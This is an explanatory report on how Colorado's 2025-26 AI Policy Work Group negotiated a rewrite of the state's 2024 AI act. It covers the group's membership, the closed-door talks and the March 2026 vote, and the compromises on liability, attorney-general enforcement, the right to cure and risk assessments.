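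A facilitator plans the meetings, keeps the discussion moving and helps the parties look for terms they can all accept, but unlike an arbitrator cannot impose a settlement. The earlier talks had no facilitator. Rodriguez had run the task force and the talks on his own bills, so the companies were negotiating with the person who had written the act they wanted to change.

By his own account, Abramson had experience with disputes of this kind. *A framework we've been building from our work in Colorado and beyond*, his mailing promoting his firm's white paper on collaborative decision making, lists school safety, criminal justice, transportation, civil rights and housing among the subjects the firm has worked on. AI is not on the list, though the mailing adds "and more".

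### The members

MeriTalk reported that the governor's office described the group as representing consumers, hospitals, school districts, other users of technology, and "large and small technology companies". Coltrain and Klamann identify four members: Furman, Molina, Anaya Robinson of the ACLU of Colorado, and Adam Burrows, co-founder of the Denver venture capital firm Range Ventures. Westword also names Adam Fox, deputy director of the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative. The Gazette names Roger Gose, the Garfield County school district's technology director, who represented the Colorado Association of School Executives and its affiliate for education technology leaders.

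The Colorado Technology Association took part and voted, but it is unclear from the reports who held its seat. The most likely person is its president, Brittany Morris Saunders, who had served on the 2024 task force.

| Bloc | Member and organization | Status | On the 2024 task force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Colorado Technology Association, possibly through Brittany Morris Saunders | Association confirmed, person unconfirmed | Morris Saunders was |
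| Developers | Adam Burrows, Range Ventures | Confirmed | No |
| Developers or deployers | Loren Furman, Colorado Chamber of Commerce | Confirmed | Yes |
| Deployers | Roger Gose, Colorado Association of School Executives | Confirmed | No |
| Deployers | Joe Theine, Colorado Hospital Association | Unconfirmed | No |
| Labor and advocacy | Anaya Robinson, ACLU of Colorado | Confirmed | Yes |
| Labor and advocacy | Marissa Molina, Community Economic Defense Project | Confirmed | No |
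| Labor and advocacy | Adam Fox, Colorado Consumer Health Initiative | Confirmed | No |
| Labor and advocacy | Sam Gilman, Community Economic Defense Project | Unconfirmed | No |
| Labor and advocacy | Kevin Vick, Colorado Education Association | Unconfirmed | No |
| Labor and advocacy | Hillary Jorgensen, Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition | Unconfirmed | No |

The blocs here are based on what each organization does, and some placements are uncertain. The Chamber represents businesses that build AI and many more that only use it. Burrows's firm works with dozens of companies, which could also be either builders or users.

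The main evidence that Theine, Vick and Jorgensen were members is the order of witnesses at the May hearing. The first two groups of witnesses included four confirmed members, Abramson, Morris Saunders and these three. Theine spoke for the hospitals, Vick for a teachers' union and Jorgensen for a disability organization. It would make sense for the sponsors to call the working group first. A hospital seat would also match the governor's description, and a union seat would match TSS Colorado's mention of labor groups. But Fox, a confirmed member, testified in a later group with several doctors, so the order of witnesses is weak evidence.

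Gilman may have worked with the group without having a seat of his own, because Molina already represented his organization. But the Gazette reports that he and Burrows carried messages between the business and consumer groups, which shows that he had an important part in the talks.

News reports do not name any large technology company as a member, although the governor referred to large companies. One or more of them may have had a seat, or the governor's office may have been counting companies that the Colorado Technology Association represented. Whether they had a seat matters because the largest companies had complained in August that the negotiators left them out.

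Seven seats are confirmed, counting the technology association's. If the hospital association, the teachers' union and the disability coalition each had one, that makes ten. Eight or nine voting members would still be unidentified, depending on which newspaper reported the correct total.

### How the group differed from the 2024 task force

The Gazette reported that five of the task force's 26 members returned, but named only Furman. Robinson is also on both lists. Morris Saunders would be a third if she held her association's seat, leaving two unidentified.

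Roughly three quarters of the group was therefore new, though some of the new members were already familiar with the subject. Burrows's firm, Range Ventures, had presented to the Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force in October 2024. Gose brought the concerns of organizations that deal with AI in schools, and Fox brought those of organizations that deal with it in health care.

The task force had included more people who study AI law and policy for a living. Margot Kaminski, a professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, spoke to its members about how to define AI. Tatiana Rice of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data privacy nonprofit, compared the act with laws in other states. Matt Scherer and Grace Gedye came from national groups that follow AI bills across the country. None of the six named members of the 2025 group came from a university or a national policy organization, although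 some of the unidentified members may have.

Clark Hill's *Colorado Working Group Agree on Fix for Controversial Colorado AI Act* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes the group's members in a common but misleading way, as "industry and civil rights and privacy experts". Industry had seats, and Robinson represented a civil rights organization. But no confirmed member came from an organization devoted mainly to privacy, though the ACLU works on privacy among many other issues. The description also leaves out Gose, who represented school districts as users of AI, and fits Molina and Fox poorly, since their organizations work mainly on economic hardship and health care. The governor's list of consumers, hospitals, schools and technology companies is closer, but it omits civil rights and labor.

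The word "experts" is also a poor fit because most of the members whose names are known are more accurately called "stakeholders." Polis himself used both words in October, when he called the members "experts and stakeholders." Burrows invests in young companies, Gose runs a school district's technology, and Furman leads a business association. They knew a good deal about the burdens the 2024 act would place on the people they represented, and they had come to negotiate over those burdens.

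## The private talks and the vote of March 2026

The working group first met on October 16, 2025, and Polis announced its agreement on March 17, 2026. Little is publicly known about the five months in between, because the group met behind closed doors and seems to have published no minutes, vote tally or earlier drafts. Colorado Newsline's *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026) describes the meetings as "not fully public", but no outlet reports a session that outsiders could attend. Most of what reporters know came from members who spoke after they had a deal. By then the members wanted legislators to leave the text alone, so they had reason to stress how much work had gone into it.

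### Eleven drafts

If Polis set a deadline for the draft, it is not public. The Gazette wrote in October that the group had even less time than the 2024 task force, which had met from late August to the end of January. That suggests the group was meant to finish around the start of the legislative session in mid-January. If that was the plan, it ran about two months over. The group took 152 days from its first meeting to the announcement, compared with 155 days between the task force's first and last meetings.

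According to TSS Colorado, the members met more often once the session began and concentrated on liability, appeals and several key definitions. The legislative calendar probably explains the change, since from January on, each week of talks left legislators less time to act before they had to adjourn by May 13. Several members had also seen Robert Rodriguez introduce a rewrite nine days before the end of the 2025 session. This time, the group finished with 57 days left.

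Axios' *Colorado's new AI bill wins support from key players* reports that members later said they had met for six months and gone through eleven drafts. The same figures appear in an article from the magazine Governing that the Colorado Chamber of Commerce (2026) excerpted on its website. The talks lasted five months and a day, so the members may have counted October and March as full months, or included their work on the bill after the announcement. Eleven drafts would mean a new one about every two weeks, and probably more often toward the end. Because the earlier drafts are not public, outsiders cannot tell when the group dropped a particular duty from the 2024 act, or who first offered a concession.

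Adam Burrows, the venture capitalist on the group, told The Gazette that liability and enforcement alone had required hundreds of hours of discussion and negotiation. Supporters of the bill gave a similar figure for the whole rewrite at its first hearing, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *SB 26-189 Colorado legislature kicks off CAIA rewrite race* (2026). These numbers depend heavily on how people count the hours. Two hundred hours of full meetings would have taken about nine hours a week, which is a lot for people who also run a business association or a school district's technology. But a two-hour meeting of eighteen people takes 36 hours of members' time, so six such meetings would total more than 200 hours, even without side conversations.

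Loren Furman of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce gave the fullest description of the talks, though it was brief. She told TSS Colorado that the members talked through their initial differences and looked for consensus on each subject in turn. Adam Fox of the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative said all sides had made concessions.

### Burrows and Gilman as go-betweens

Burrows and Sam Gilman of the Community Economic Defense Project carried messages between the business and consumer groups. "We were pretty skeptical at the beginning because people were so divided," Burrows told The Gazette.

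Burrows and Gilman each had a side in the dispute. Burrows told Coltrain and Klamann that the 2024 act would have affected every company his firm works with. He called its reporting requirements and broad definitions "massive, unnecessary and pointless burdens on businesses". Gilman's organization works for people who could be rejected by automated systems. The group already had a neutral facilitator, Berrick Abramson, so the two men most likely helped because their own sides trusted them.

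A go-between is useful mainly because he can test an offer before anyone has to make it. As an invented example, suppose the business members were willing to let a rejected job applicant ask for a human review, as long as an employer could refuse when a review was impractical. If Furman had said this in a meeting, the advocates could have treated it as her opening position and asked for more. Burrows could instead have asked Gilman privately whether the advocates would accept those terms. If they would not, the business side would have conceded nothing. Neither Burrows nor Gilman has said publicly which offers he carried or how the two of them divided the work with Abramson.

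The arrangement addressed a weakness of the August 2025 talks, the confusion over who had agreed to what. Negotiators are less likely to mistake a partial deal for a complete one when each side has one known contact. But Burrows's contacts were mostly with young companies, and he praised the final text for what it would do for small and medium-sized businesses in particular. It is unclear whether anyone carried messages to and from the largest technology companies.

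### Pressure from outside the room

Three outside factors affected the talks: the 2024 act's effective date, an executive order from President Donald Trump, and the departure of Palantir, a data analysis company based in Denver.

| Date | The talks | Outside events |
|---|---|---|
| October 16, 2025 | First meeting | |
| December 11, 2025 | | Trump signs an order against state AI laws |
| Mid-January 2026 | Members begin to meet more often | The legislative session opens |
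| February 2026 | Work continues on liability, appeals and definitions | Palantir says it will move to Miami |
| March 11, 2026 | Members postpone the final vote more than once around this time | A federal list of "onerous" state AI laws falls due |
| March 16, 2026 | Talks run into the night | The Washington Post reports a new push in Congress to block state AI rules |
| March 17, 2026 | Polis announces the agreement | |
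| May 13, 2026 | | The session ends |
| June 30, 2026 | | The 2024 act takes effect if nobody changes it |

The June 30 deadline gave businesses and schools a clear reason to settle, since Burrows and Roger Gose both considered the act a heavy burden on the people they represented. But Furman was ready to support another delay, so the deadline put less pressure on both sides than it seemed to.

Trump's order partly targeted Colorado. As Roll Call reported, he directed the Justice Department to sue states over AI laws that the administration considered burdensome, and gave the Commerce Department and his adviser David Sacks 90 days to identify such laws. States whose laws they identified could lose federal money, including high-speed internet grants. He cited Colorado's act as an example of state laws that make companies "embed ideological bias within models". The order also implied that the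 act would force companies to alter truthful AI outputs, but Government Technology's *Colorado AI Group Reveals Its Approved Policy Guidelines* points out that no Colorado law requires this.

In February, during the talks, Furman told Roll Call that she had not seen "a lot of attention paid" to the order. She explained that Democrats controlled the state government and felt that the legislature would make its own decisions. If the federal government sued, she expected Phil Weiser to fight the case. Her explanation is about the mood at the Capitol, so her remark is weaker evidence of what members said in the meetings.

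Others thought federal pressure mattered more. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates* reports that White House efforts and technology industry lobbying helped push state legislatures toward simpler disclosure rules. According to Colorado Newsline, Rodriguez told a Senate committee in May that the replacement bill responded to an administration that had "decided to go a different direction on regulating AI". But Bloomberg was describing a trend across several states, and Rodriguez was not in the working group.

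The timing supports Furman's view. Rodriguez's own bills had dropped the duty of reasonable care in April and August 2025, months before Trump signed his order, and Polis had told the group in October to stay close to national standards. The retreat from the 2024 act was well under way by December. Trump's order may have made some advocates more willing to accept a law that would be harder to attack, but no member has said so publicly. The federal government's court challenge came too late to affect the vote. In April, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit against the act by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, according to the Miami Herald's *After two years of struggle, lawmakers are poised to rewrite* (2026).

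Palantir's decision in February to move its headquarters from Denver to Miami gave the act's critics a large local example. TSS Colorado writes that people blamed the act for the move. The Gazette more cautiously reports that a multibillion-dollar technology company that had recently decided to leave the state, presumably Palantir, cited the act as "a cause of concern" and compared it to the European Union's AI law. The company may still have left for other reasons, so this does not establish that Palantir moved because of the act.

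Palantir's departure became a talking point at the Capitol. On February 18, while a bill to decriminalize sex work was pending, Senator Mark Baisley joked on the Senate floor that Colorado was replacing the AI industry with prostitution. No member of the working group seems to have commented publicly on how the departure affected the talks. Furman came closest in May, in testimony reported by Axios, when she said the group had tried to keep Colorado "a place where companies want to do business", but she could have said the same in 2024. The business side had been warning for almost two years that companies would leave, so the departure probably strengthened an argument that the other members already knew well.

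### The last days before the vote

The members postponed their final vote repeatedly as late disagreements came up. One, according to Coltrain and Klamann, was whether to exempt hospitals and the insurance industry from the law altogether. This was a large question to leave open so late, since health care and insurance were two of the fields the 2024 act covered.

Furman said that discussions of other parts of the text went so late into the night of Monday, March 16, that she suggested another delay. No one has said publicly what was still in dispute that night or why the group went ahead.

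Marr (2026) reported the announcement in *Colorado AI Law to Target Transparency Under Gov. Polis Rewrite* at 2:47 p.m. Denver time on Tuesday. Government Technology dates the group's approval to the same day, though that may be the date of the announcement. According to MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, the official statement had the draft bill attached, so anyone can read what the members approved. The roughly ten earlier versions remain private.

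In the statement, Polis thanked the members for reaching "a unanimous agreement on AI policy" and said he looked forward to supporting the framework as it moved through the legislature.

### Two ways to vote yes

The members had at least two ways to approve the framework. They could accept the text as it stood or vote yes with "targeted revisions", which meant sending it forward while asking for changes. Nearly every member asked for revisions, according to Coltrain and Klamann. Burrows said he was one of the few who voted for the framework as it was.

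The exact form of the ballot is uncertain, but two voters' descriptions fit a single ballot with two kinds of yes better than two separate votes. Burrows said he chose the text as written, and the Colorado Technology Association described its vote as a yes based on revisions. However, Coltrain and Klamann write that nearly everyone "also voted" for revisions, which could mean that the group voted first on the framework and then on whether to change it. The ballot may also have offered a no or an abstention, but nobody is known to have chosen either.

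Of the eighteen or nineteen votes, only those of Burrows and the technology association are public. According to Colorado Public Radio's *AI policy group makes recommendations* (2026), the association's president, Brittany Morris Saunders, said it looked forward to "continuing the dialogue" on protecting consumers while letting innovation thrive. She did not say which revisions the association wanted.

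On the day of the announcement, Representative Brianna Titone, who had sponsored the 2024 act, told Colorado Public Radio that the voting members did agree, but that "there were many caveats to their 'yes' votes". In an email to StateScoop, she wrote of "a lot of yes with caveats", adding "as I understand". She was not a member of the group and was repeating what she had heard, but her account matches that of Coltrain and Klamann, who had spoken to members.

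Members who voted yes with revisions could have wanted different things. For example, the framework requires human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". An advocate might vote yes and ask the legislature to remove that phrase, so that every rejected applicant could get a review, while an employer's representative might vote yes and ask for a broader exception. Both votes would count toward unanimity, although no bill could satisfy both members. These requests are hypothetical because the members did not publish a list of the revisions they wanted. Coltrain and Klamann warned of the same problem, writing that each member might want different changes and that some could "rankle" the others.

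The members' positions on the bill in May are a poor guide to what they had wanted to revise in March, because Rodriguez had since shortened the period in which companies could fix violations and set an end date for it. Burrows, who had accepted the framework without changes in March, objected to this part of the bill, according to The Gazette's *Colorado lawmakers advance rewrite of 2024 law to regulate artificial intelligence* (2026). His objection is therefore not evidence of what the members wanted to revise in March, and the same may be true of others' objections.

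As far as is known, every voting member agreed to send the text forward, and in that sense Polis's word "unanimous" was accurate. But the phrase "agreement on AI policy" overstated the result of the vote. Members described it more accurately when they told Axios that they had unanimously pushed the language forward. Some outlets, including Government Technology, reported unanimous support without mentioning the revisions, while Marr attributed the claim to Polis.

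Even with its caveats, the vote achieved more than any earlier attempt. The 2024 task force had proposed no wording, and the August 2025 deal had lacked the consent of the companies it would bind. This time the technology association, the Chamber, the ACLU of Colorado and the school executives all considered a full draft bill, and none is known to have rejected it. Any member who wanted changes but was unwilling to reject the draft over them had still made a real concession.

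### No plan for the legislature

The group had not decided how it would get the framework through the legislature. Furman and others said they wanted to keep the members together while legislators and outside interests proposed amendments. But the members had no agreed process for deciding which of their own revisions to support, or how to respond if a legislator offered an amendment that half of them liked.

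Anaya Robinson of the ACLU of Colorado said it would be interesting to see whether the task force could "stick together" and oversee the draft in its current form, and he called the process from there "clear as mud". He did not say in those remarks how he had voted or what he would change in the text.

Other members responded differently that day. Gose hoped the framework would proceed "without major changes". Marissa Molina of the Community Economic Defense Project called it "real progress" but said her side would work to keep it centered on consumers and make sure it worked in practice, which left room for amendments. Although the governor had already announced the text as agreed, Furman said it was not "a completely finished product" and that revisions were still coming in.

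The draft also had no confirmed sponsor. Rodriguez was the obvious candidate. On the day of the announcement, he said he had told the governor's office his priorities: consumers should have access to the decision and an opportunity to correct it. He also wanted the law to be enforceable. The next day, after a first look at the draft, he said the group was "not throwing the baby out with the bath water", according to Axios' *Colorado nears deal to amend AI law*. He was willing to sponsor a bill based on the draft, but he had already found parts he wanted to change.

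## The dispute over liability and enforcement

The August 2025 deal had collapsed over liability, and the working group found the issue no easier to resolve. In *Rodriguez introduces new AI bill, drawing kudos from business and consumer groups* (2026), The Sum & Substance reported that one business representative said liability "was the hardest part to figure out" because consumer and business groups were so far apart.

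An applicant who suffers discrimination can already sue for damages, mainly under the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act. The members had to decide how a developer and a deployer would share those damages, and who could punish a company for breaking the new law's own rules, for example by not telling applicants that it was using software to score them.

### What each side wanted

Developers did not want to be liable for their customers' decisions. During the special session, the Colorado Chamber of Commerce argued in its *ACTION ALERT* (2025) that developers never deal with consumers and lack the data to tell whether an employment decision is discriminatory. Employers are already liable for discrimination in hiring, and the Chamber wanted that liability to stay with them.

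Robert Rodriguez challenged this position at his bill's first hearing that August, according to The Sum & Substance's *Liability provision is newest obstacle for reform of artificial-intelligence regulations*. He asked Adams Price, chairman of the Colorado Technology Association's board, whether a developer should be liable if its system caused harm even though a customer had used it unmodified and as intended. Price answered that someone should be liable, but he did not think both companies should be. That seemed to leave the Denver company liable for bias in software it had used exactly as the vendor instructed. Rodriguez said this worried him because a deployer may not know everything about the system it is buying.

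Deployers had reason to want developers to share the cost, but joint liability could make deployers pay for a vendor's mistakes as well as their own. Amy Bhikha, chief data officer of the state's information technology office, warned at the same hearing that joint liability could create "substantial legal liability" for the state if a vendor misused a system. Rachel Beck of the Colorado Chamber Foundation testified that developers and deployers each wanted to be responsible for the parts they controlled. She said that developers cannot control how their customers customize a system, and that deployers do not build the underlying system.

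Consumer and labor groups had backed the August bill, which would have let a job applicant collect all her damages from either the software vendor or the employer. An applicant usually cannot tell whether the software or the employer's use of it caused her rejection. Rodriguez also wanted the law to set a precedent, and told the Senate that Colorado could be the first state with AI guardrails that "result in liability for these systems when they cause harm," Route Fifty reported.

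### Who pays, and what happens if one company cannot

In a hypothetical case, a court finds that the résumé software led the Denver company to reject an applicant because of her age and sets her damages at $100,000. The court assigns 30 percent of the fault to the developer, which trained the software on biased data, and 70 percent to the deployer, which ignored signs that the scores were wrong.

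Under joint and several liability, the rule in the August bill, she could demand the full $100,000 from either company. A company that paid more than its share could then use a right of contribution to recover the excess from the other. The Colorado Code already provides a general right of contribution in *§ 13-50.5-102. Right to Contribution* (2021), and Rodriguez's last amendment in August included one. Under relative fault, the rule in the framework, each company would owe her only its own share.

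| | Joint and several liability | Relative fault |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies can pay | She can collect $100,000 from either one. If the developer pays it all, it can recover $70,000 from the deployer. | She collects $30,000 from the developer and $70,000 from the deployer. |
| The deployer is insolvent | The developer pays her $100,000 and cannot recover the deployer's $70,000. | She collects $30,000 and loses $70,000. |
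| The developer is insolvent | The deployer pays her $100,000 and cannot recover the developer's $30,000. | She collects $70,000 and loses $30,000. |

If both companies can pay, joint liability and relative fault produce the same final result, although joint liability makes it easier for the applicant to collect. If one company is insolvent, joint liability makes the solvent company cover the unpaid share, while relative fault leaves the applicant with that loss.

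The Chamber's main example against joint liability was a business that was 5 percent at fault but had to pay 100 percent of the damages. If the damages were $100,000, the business would owe $5,000 under relative fault but could have to pay the full amount under joint liability. The example is correct but leaves out the right of contribution, which would let the business recover the other company's share. The business would bear the whole cost only if it could not collect. Still, this is a serious risk for a large vendor with many small customers, because applicants would have good reason to pursue the company with the most money. That may be why the largest technology companies fought the August bill so hard.

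Existing Colorado law also supported the Chamber's position. In 1986 the legislature adopted a "pro rata" rule as part of a tort reform package, according to *Application of the Pro Rata Liability Statute*. Under the statute, *C.R.S. Section 13-21-111.5*, a defendant in an injury case pays only for its own share of the fault, unless it consciously conspired with others to do wrong. Colorado courts apply this rule strictly. In *Blakeland v Taghavi* (2023), a case about environmental damage to property, the Colorado Court of Appeals held that the statute rules out joint and several liability even when the damage can't be divided between the defendants. The August bill, as the Colorado General Assembly published it, would have expressly overridden the statute for AI systems.

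The working group's choice of relative fault therefore matched the rule in most other Colorado injury cases. The choice still mattered because the 1986 statute covers "an injury to person or property", and lawyers could dispute whether a lost job opportunity qualifies. The Colorado AI Policy Work Group's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), the full text of the framework, settles the question for discrimination cases involving these systems. It allows joint liability only where existing law permits it.

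Relative fault can also make a case harder to bring. Under the 1986 statute, a defendant can blame a company that the plaintiff did not sue, usually by giving notice within ninety days after the case begins. If courts allowed this in AI cases, an applicant who sued only the Denver company might collect $70,000 and have to pursue the vendor separately for the rest. She could sue both together under the framework, but she would then have to show what was wrong with software she had never seen. Coltrain and Klamann noted that the framework leaves courts to divide liability case by case.

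Developers gained the most from this term because they no longer risked paying an insolvent customer's share of damages. Deployers also no longer risked covering an insolvent vendor's share. The consumer side gave up the assurance that an applicant would collect in full as long as one of the companies could pay.

Developers made a concession too. In August the Chamber had urged legislators to reject any amendment that would "shift liability onto developers". A rival draft published by the Colorado General Assembly for the special session was meant to exempt developers who neither intended nor knowingly facilitated discrimination. Under the framework, a developer "may be held liable" for discrimination along with its customer, with no such exception for developers who meant no harm. Holland & Knight (2026) point out that the 2024 act had no explicit rules on sharing liability. The consumer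 side therefore did worse than it would have under the August bill, but on this point it improved on the law due to take effect in June.

Loren Furman, the Chamber's president, told TSS Colorado in March that she was particularly happy with how the framework assigned liability. Dennis Dougherty of the Colorado AFL-CIO was more reserved, saying in May that his coalition was "cautiously optimistic" about the resulting bill, which he thought offered a way to hold both developers and businesses using AI accountable, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado Lawmakers Advance Revisions to Landmark AI Regulations* (2026). The bill's liability section closely follows the framework's. No consumer member of the group seems to have explained publicly why their side gave up joint liability.

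### When a customer misuses the product

A developer is liable under the framework only if the deployer used the system in a way that the developer "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for" and the system's output materially influenced the decision. Suppose the vendor sells its software only for ranking job applicants, and the Denver company uses it to decide which employees to lay off. If the layoffs discriminate against older workers, only the company is liable.

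This protects developers more than either version of the August bill did. The bill's original safe harbor covered only vendors that had taken all reasonable steps to prevent the misuse. Rodriguez's amendment replaced that safe harbor with three situations in which a developer would be jointly liable, any one of which was enough:

- The deployer used the system for its intended or advertised purpose.
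- The deployer used it in a manner that the developer intended or reasonably anticipated.
- The deployer did not materially alter the output with data of its own that involved its independent judgment.

Under the last of these, the vendor could have been liable for the layoffs even if it had forbidden that use, as long as the Denver company had not altered the scores. The framework also drops the foresight and reasonable-steps tests. A vendor that expected customers to use its software for layoffs and did nothing to stop them would still have a good defense if it had never sold, advertised or set up the software for that purpose.

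The consumer side did keep one useful safeguard, which is that advertising counts as well as contracts. A vendor would therefore have trouble promoting its software for layoffs while relying on small print that forbids that use. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon concluded in a client note, *Working Group Proposes Revamping Colorado AI Act*, that a developer's risk would depend on how it sells or markets its product.

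### Contracts between developers and deployers

Dividing liability by relative fault would have little effect if a vendor could use a contract to pass its share back to the customer. Software contracts often contain an indemnity, a promise by one company to cover the other's losses. In the example, a vendor with enough bargaining power could make the Denver company promise to reimburse it for any discrimination claim. The vendor would pay the applicant $30,000 and then bill the company for the same amount.

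The framework voids such a promise where it covers a company's liability for its own part in unlawful discrimination. The ban applies in both directions, so a large employer could not make a small startup cover its $70,000 either. The only exception is that a developer can enforce an indemnity if the customer used the system outside its intended purpose and the developer had supplied the required documents on the system's uses and limits. Both companies can buy insurance against these claims.

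The framework's ban on indemnities applies to damages under Colorado's anti-discrimination laws, not to penalties for missing notices. Some press and law firm summaries missed or misstated this ban. TSS Colorado reported that the framework does not limit the enforceability of contracts between developers and deployers, which is true only of their other terms. Shook, Hardy & Bacon wrote that the framework invalidates indemnities for violations of the proposed bill.

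Colorado's 1986 statute already had a similar ban for construction contracts. The legislature added it because construction businesses were using contracts to shift responsibility for their own negligence. The framework's ban mainly hurts companies strong enough to dictate terms, which will often be the vendor when the customer is a school district or a small business. Applicants benefit indirectly, because a vendor that must pay its own share has more reason to look for bias in its software.

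### Relying on existing discrimination law

The applicant's $100,000 would come from a case under existing state law. The framework creates no new kind of discrimination claim and only determines how the companies divide the payment. It also narrowed developers' liability, because its rules on sharing fault apply only to discrimination, while the August bill as introduced covered violations of any law.

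This approach largely answered Polis's 2024 complaint about intent. Whether a claimant must prove intent now depends on the discrimination law she sues under, as it would if a human had made the decision. The approach also dropped businesses' duty of reasonable care, so holding them liable now requires proof of actual discrimination.

In return, businesses lost the 2024 act's presumption of reasonable care and its defense for companies that found and fixed their own violations. The Future of Privacy Forum (2026) lists both among the provisions that SB 26-189 removed, and neither appears in the framework. Neither complying with the framework nor using an automated system is a defense to a discrimination claim, so a company could send every required notice and still lose in court. Shook, Hardy & Bacon considered the loss of the defenses less serious than it looks because the new duties are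 clearer and so easier to meet.

### The attorney general as sole enforcer

Only the attorney general can enforce the framework's own rules, so no one else could sue the Denver company for failing to tell applicants about the software, or the vendor for failing to document the software's limits. A violation counts as an unfair or deceptive trade practice under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, which sets a maximum fine of $20,000 per violation. The 2024 act relied on the same law and the same maximum. If the company failed to send 580 rejected applicants the explanations it owed them, and a court treated each missing explanation as a separate violation, the maximum fine would be $11.6 million.

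Applicants have no private right of action, so they cannot themselves sue over a missing notice. The framework also overrides any part of the consumer protection act that conflicts with the attorney general's exclusive role, which removes another possible basis for a lawsuit. But it preserves rights under other laws, including discrimination, consumer protection and product liability law, so an applicant can still sue over discrimination itself.

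Furman said she also particularly liked the bar on a new private right of action. The bar protected businesses from class actions over paperwork, in which a single faulty notice could produce thousands of claims. Neither the 2024 act nor the August bill had let individuals sue, so the consumer side failed to win a new right rather than giving up one it had. Many advocates wanted that right, and Reed Smith reported that some witnesses at the May hearing were still asking for it.

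With no private suits, enforcement of the notices depends on how many cases one office can handle. Phil Weiser, who had worried in 2025 about having to police every deployer, had said the focus should be on developers. The framework has fewer duties to police, but it still covers deployers of every size. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the fiscal year that began in July 2026, on the assumption that the work would take an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. The new duties start only halfway through that year, so the amount doesn't predict later budgets, but it suggests that legislators expected few cases at first.

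The members also could not know who would enforce the law. Term limits required Weiser to leave office in January 2027, just as the new duties would begin. A successor less interested in the subject might bring no cases, and applicants who never received their notices would have no other way to enforce the law.

### Ninety days to fix a violation

Under the framework's right to cure, the attorney general must send a company written notice before suing and give it ninety days to fix the problem. If the Denver company received a notice on March 1, it would have until May 30 to correct the violation and send a written statement describing what it had done. If it did both, it would owe no civil penalty for that violation, but the attorney general could still ask a court to order the company not to repeat it.

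The right to cure has limits, which Mayer Brown's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* (2026) omits from its summary. A company has no right to a cure period if the attorney general can show that it knowingly broke the law, or if it has done so repeatedly. If a violation comes to light during a case already under way, fixing it within ninety days can only help persuade the court to reduce the penalty. A cure also doesn't affect damages for discrimination, so the applicant would still have her claim for $100,000.

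Adam Burrows told The Gazette (2026) that the right to cure was a sticking point inside the group. Businesses wanted it because they feared fines for mistakes they did not know they had made, an argument one defender of the provision made in KUNC's *Colorado's AI compromise would drop requirement that companies explain how their technology* (2026). The concern is reasonable for a school district or a small employer, especially in the first years of a law whose details the attorney general has yet to write.

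But the provision weakens the incentive to comply early. The 2024 act's defense rewarded companies that looked for their own mistakes, whereas under the framework a company could wait for the attorney general's letter. It would keep the right to cure a first violation if it never checked its notices, but would risk losing that right if it checked, found a gap and ignored it.

The framework does not define what counts as a cure. The Denver company might only need to start sending notices to future applicants, or it might also need to write to everyone it had rejected without an explanation. Even then, the letters might arrive months after someone else had taken the job. The consumer side accepted this and a cure period with no end date, and in return got the exceptions for knowing and repeated violations. Legislators later shortened the period and made it temporary.

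Berrick Abramson, who facilitated the talks, told senators in May that every substantive element of the framework "represents a significant compromise", according to The Sum & Substance's *Once-controversial AI regulatory bill gets unanimous backing in first committee*. Both sides gave up positions on liability that they had defended in August, but businesses gave up much less on enforcement, because they kept the attorney general as sole enforcer and gained a right to cure.

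## The disputes over risk assessments, appeals and exemptions

Besides liability and enforcement, the members had to settle what companies should do before something went wrong, what a rejected applicant could ask for, and which software and industries the law would cover.

### Assessments and the duty of care

The 2024 act was meant to prevent discrimination by requiring companies to look for it. The framework drops the act's duty of reasonable care, annual impact assessments, risk management programs, yearly reviews and reports of discrimination to the attorney general. *Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Law Could Be on the Chopping Block*, which Argento and Gordon wrote for clients of the employment law firm Littler, reports that the framework also drops the website statements and the general duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system.

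What remains is mostly documentation. Under the Colorado AI Policy Work Group's text, the résumé vendor would have to give the Denver company:

- a statement of the software's intended uses and its known harmful or inappropriate ones
- the categories of data behind it, as far as the vendor knew them
- its known limitations and risks
- instructions for using it, monitoring it and having a person review its results
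- whatever else the company reasonably needed to write its own notices to applicants

The vendor would also have to announce material updates within a reasonable time. Both companies would have to keep records for three years. Before making a decision, the Denver company would only have to notify applicants that it used such software.

The framework's list of what a vendor must disclose resembles the one in the 2024 act, but it omits the act's requirement that the vendor describe how it tested for discrimination. The vendor must disclose only "known" risks, and nothing in the framework requires it to look for them. A vendor that never checked how its software scored applicants over fifty could truthfully report that it knew of no age bias. The vendor could still have to pay damages if the software did discriminate, and the group relied on that threat to partly replace the act's duties.

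Startups and their investors wanted the old duties gone largely because compliance is a fixed cost. A company with ten customers needs almost as much legal advice to set up a compliance program as one with ten thousand, and it has to pay for that advice before it has much revenue. The 2024 act's small-business exemption covered only deployers, so it did not help startups that sold software. Many startups also build on other developers' open-source models, and The Gazette reported that critics expected the act to penalize businesses for bias in those models. Adam Burrows, who invests in young companies, told the newspaper that the end of the compliance and reporting requirements was a huge win for businesses and consumers. The benefit to consumers is less clear, since they gain only if the rights they received in exchange are worth more to them than the assessments were.

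No member has publicly said what the advocates got for giving up the assessments, but comparing the texts gives a fair idea. The advocates had already made much of the concession in August 2025, when consumer and labor groups supported Robert Rodriguez's Sunshine Act, which dropped the duty of care, the risk programs and the appeals. Compared with that bill, they lost joint liability and the vendor's analysis of how its software might break the law, but regained a right to ask for human review. Compared with the 2024 act, they gained explicit rules on developers' liability, a stricter definition of human review, and coverage of banks and of software too simple to count as AI. Burrows told Coltrain and Klamann that the result was "much more surgical" and kept the protections that consumer groups felt they really needed.

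The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon described the change as a shift from assessments before a system is used to duties after an adverse decision. Mayer Brown thought the framework had more in common with data privacy laws than with the European Union's AI Act. Privacy rights are a poor way to find discrimination because they work one person at a time. A 55-year-old applicant could learn why the Denver company had rejected her, but not that its software gave lower scores to nearly everyone her age, a pattern an impact assessment was supposed to look for.

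### Appeals and the refused loan

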